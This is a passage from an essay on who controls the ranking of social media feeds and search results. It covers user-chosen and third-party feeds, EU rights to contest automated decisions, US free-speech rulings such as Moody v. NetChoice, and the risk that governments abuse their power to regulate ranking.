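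People who stay with a default feed aren't necessarily happy with it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts from their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts, which were angrier and made them feel worse about the other political side. They might have liked to use the algorithm for everything except politics, but they could only choose one feed or the other.

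Some platforms offer finer controls, but these may do less than people expect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) tested YouTube's buttons for rejecting unwanted videos, using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of similar recommendations. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel worked better but still prevented fewer than half.

These rights slightly reduce secrecy and make it easier to leave a particular feed, but the same company still controls every option on its platform.

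#### Feeds from other people

The social network Bluesky lets people outside the company create feeds. When a user opens one, the app gets a list of posts from the feed maker's server and displays them in the order listed. A birdwatcher can use a stranger's feed of bird photographs and drop it the next day without losing her account or her followers. On X, she would have to give up her followers to escape the company's ranking.

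This design addresses both concentration and lack of exit, because many people can rank the same posts and users can easily switch between the rankings. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) found about 40,000 such feeds, but most ran on a single outside service, so much of the system would have stopped working if that service had failed. New users also start with Bluesky's own feeds. The number of feeds therefore doesn't show how widely people have spread their attention.

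Francis Fukuyama and others have proposed a similar arrangement for the large platforms, in which independent companies called middleware providers would rank or filter Facebook's posts for users who chose them. Nearly everything on Bluesky is public, but Facebook posts often aren't. If a user asks an outside company to rank her feed, it may need to read posts her friends wrote for a small group, and they haven't agreed to that. Cambridge Analytica got much of its data in a similar way, through people who installed an app that exposed their friends' information. Middleware could still work for public posts, but somebody would have to pay for it, and advertising would give the new companies some of the same incentives as the platforms.

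#### Contesting an automated decision

Someone whom software has rejected for a job or a loan can't fix that by choosing a different feed, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives her other rights. A company generally may not let software alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, for instance if she has explicitly consented, but even then she can usually demand that a person review the case, and she can give her own view and contest the result.

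European courts have made it harder for a company to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That year an Amsterdam appeals court decided that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated means, because the human involvement it could show was little more than symbolic. A European job applicant like Harari's could use the same argument against an employer that never looks at people below a cut-off.

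A person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain how the system used the person's data in terms they can understand, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

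Under these rulings, blaming the software for a rejection would be a poor defence for an employer in Europe. But most rejected applicants never learn what part software played, and few will go to court over one job. These rights reduce secrecy and let some people challenge a bad decision. Many employers can still buy the same software, however, and the rights rarely apply to search results or feeds because the effect on any one person is usually too small.

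### Whether ranking is protected speech

In the United States, companies can object that a law on ranking violates their freedom of speech. In 1974, the Supreme Court ruled that a state can't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism. If ranking a feed is like choosing stories for a front page, the government may not be allowed to dictate the ranking either.

The Supreme Court largely accepted this comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had forbidden large platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The justices returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not properly examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that when Facebook or YouTube selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules, it engages in expression. The government may not change the selection just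 because it wants a better balance of opinions.

The majority expressly left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own content standards. This is a large exception, because much of a feed depends on predicted clicks and likes. But people at X chose the weights for those predictions, so it is unclear whether the ranking expresses X's opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about companies that leave the judgment to an AI model, since there may be no human opinion for the law to protect.

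Claiming ranking as speech can also expose a company to liability. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting it. The court reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, TikTok may be liable for it.

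Even if free speech law fully protected ranking, several checks would remain. Newspapers have free speech too, but in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law still applied to the Associated Press, a news agency whose rules let members keep their competitors out. Mehta's remedies are similar because they restrict Google's contracts and require it to share data, but do not dictate the order of its results. A duty to disclose facts about ranking may also survive, although *Moody* did not settle how much disclosure a state can demand. The British requirement to use the same criteria for everyone would be more vulnerable in an American court because it directly governs the order of results.

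The speech objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that American governments can control the content of rankings, and they mostly shouldn't. But the owners' power may still be harmful. The more the Constitution protects an owner's choice of what people see, the more those people need a competing service or an easy way to leave.

### Whether regulation gives the state the power it is meant to prevent

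The other objection is that a government able to correct rankings could also abuse them. China's government already does this by requiring platforms to promote the Party's values, and Harari worries that nationalising data would carry the same risk.

A 2014 New York case shows that guarding against one of the two dangers can mean allowing the other. Eight supporters of democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, for leaving their writings out of results shown in the United States. They said it did so at the Chinese government's request. The judge dismissed the case, ruling that Baidu's selection of results was protected speech. His decision stopped an American court from dictating a search ranking, but it also protected a ranking that, according to the writers, the Chinese government had dictated.

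Elected governments can also be tempted to influence ranking. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice to lead the Federal Trade Commission, warned Google that Gmail's spam filter might be breaking consumer law by catching more Republican than Democratic emails. Google replied that the filter used objective signals and treated all senders alike. The warning was justified if the filter was biased, but a company that fears a regulator might let more of one party's messages through whatever the evidence shows. Political pressure can also favour companies. In January 2025 British ministers replaced the CMA's chairman because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth, and his interim successor had run Amazon's British business.

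One reply is that some rules give officials much less room for abuse than others. The CMA can check whether Google gave 30 days' notice, or favoured a publisher because of its advertising, without knowing the publisher's views on immigration, whereas an official who enforces "positive energy" has to judge opinions. Most of the British and European duties are closer to the first kind of rule, although the word "objective" leaves the CMA some discretion, and the ban on self-preferencing requires the Commission to decide which companies count as Google's rivals.

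Some parts of the Digital Services Act come closer to judging content. The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and a critic could reasonably ask who decides what harms public debate. During a serious threat to security or public health, the Commission can require them to take special measures for up to three months at a time. The platforms choose the measures, but a company that wants to please the Commission may remove more content than it has to.

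Courts are the other main safeguard. In 2024 an EU court cancelled a €1.49 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Google over advertising contracts. A Chinese platform could not realistically win a similar case against the Party. This difference matters more than whether a country regulates ranking at all, since a government that can ignore its courts doesn't need a ranking law to pressure a company.

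The danger also depends on how a government that turned authoritarian could use existing rules. If it already had the power to order platforms to reduce certain risks, it could begin by redefining those risks. In a market with many search engines and thousands of independent feeds, it would have to take control of them one by one. That is a reason to prefer data sharing and user-chosen feeds where they can work, although they have not yet drawn many users away from the largest companies.
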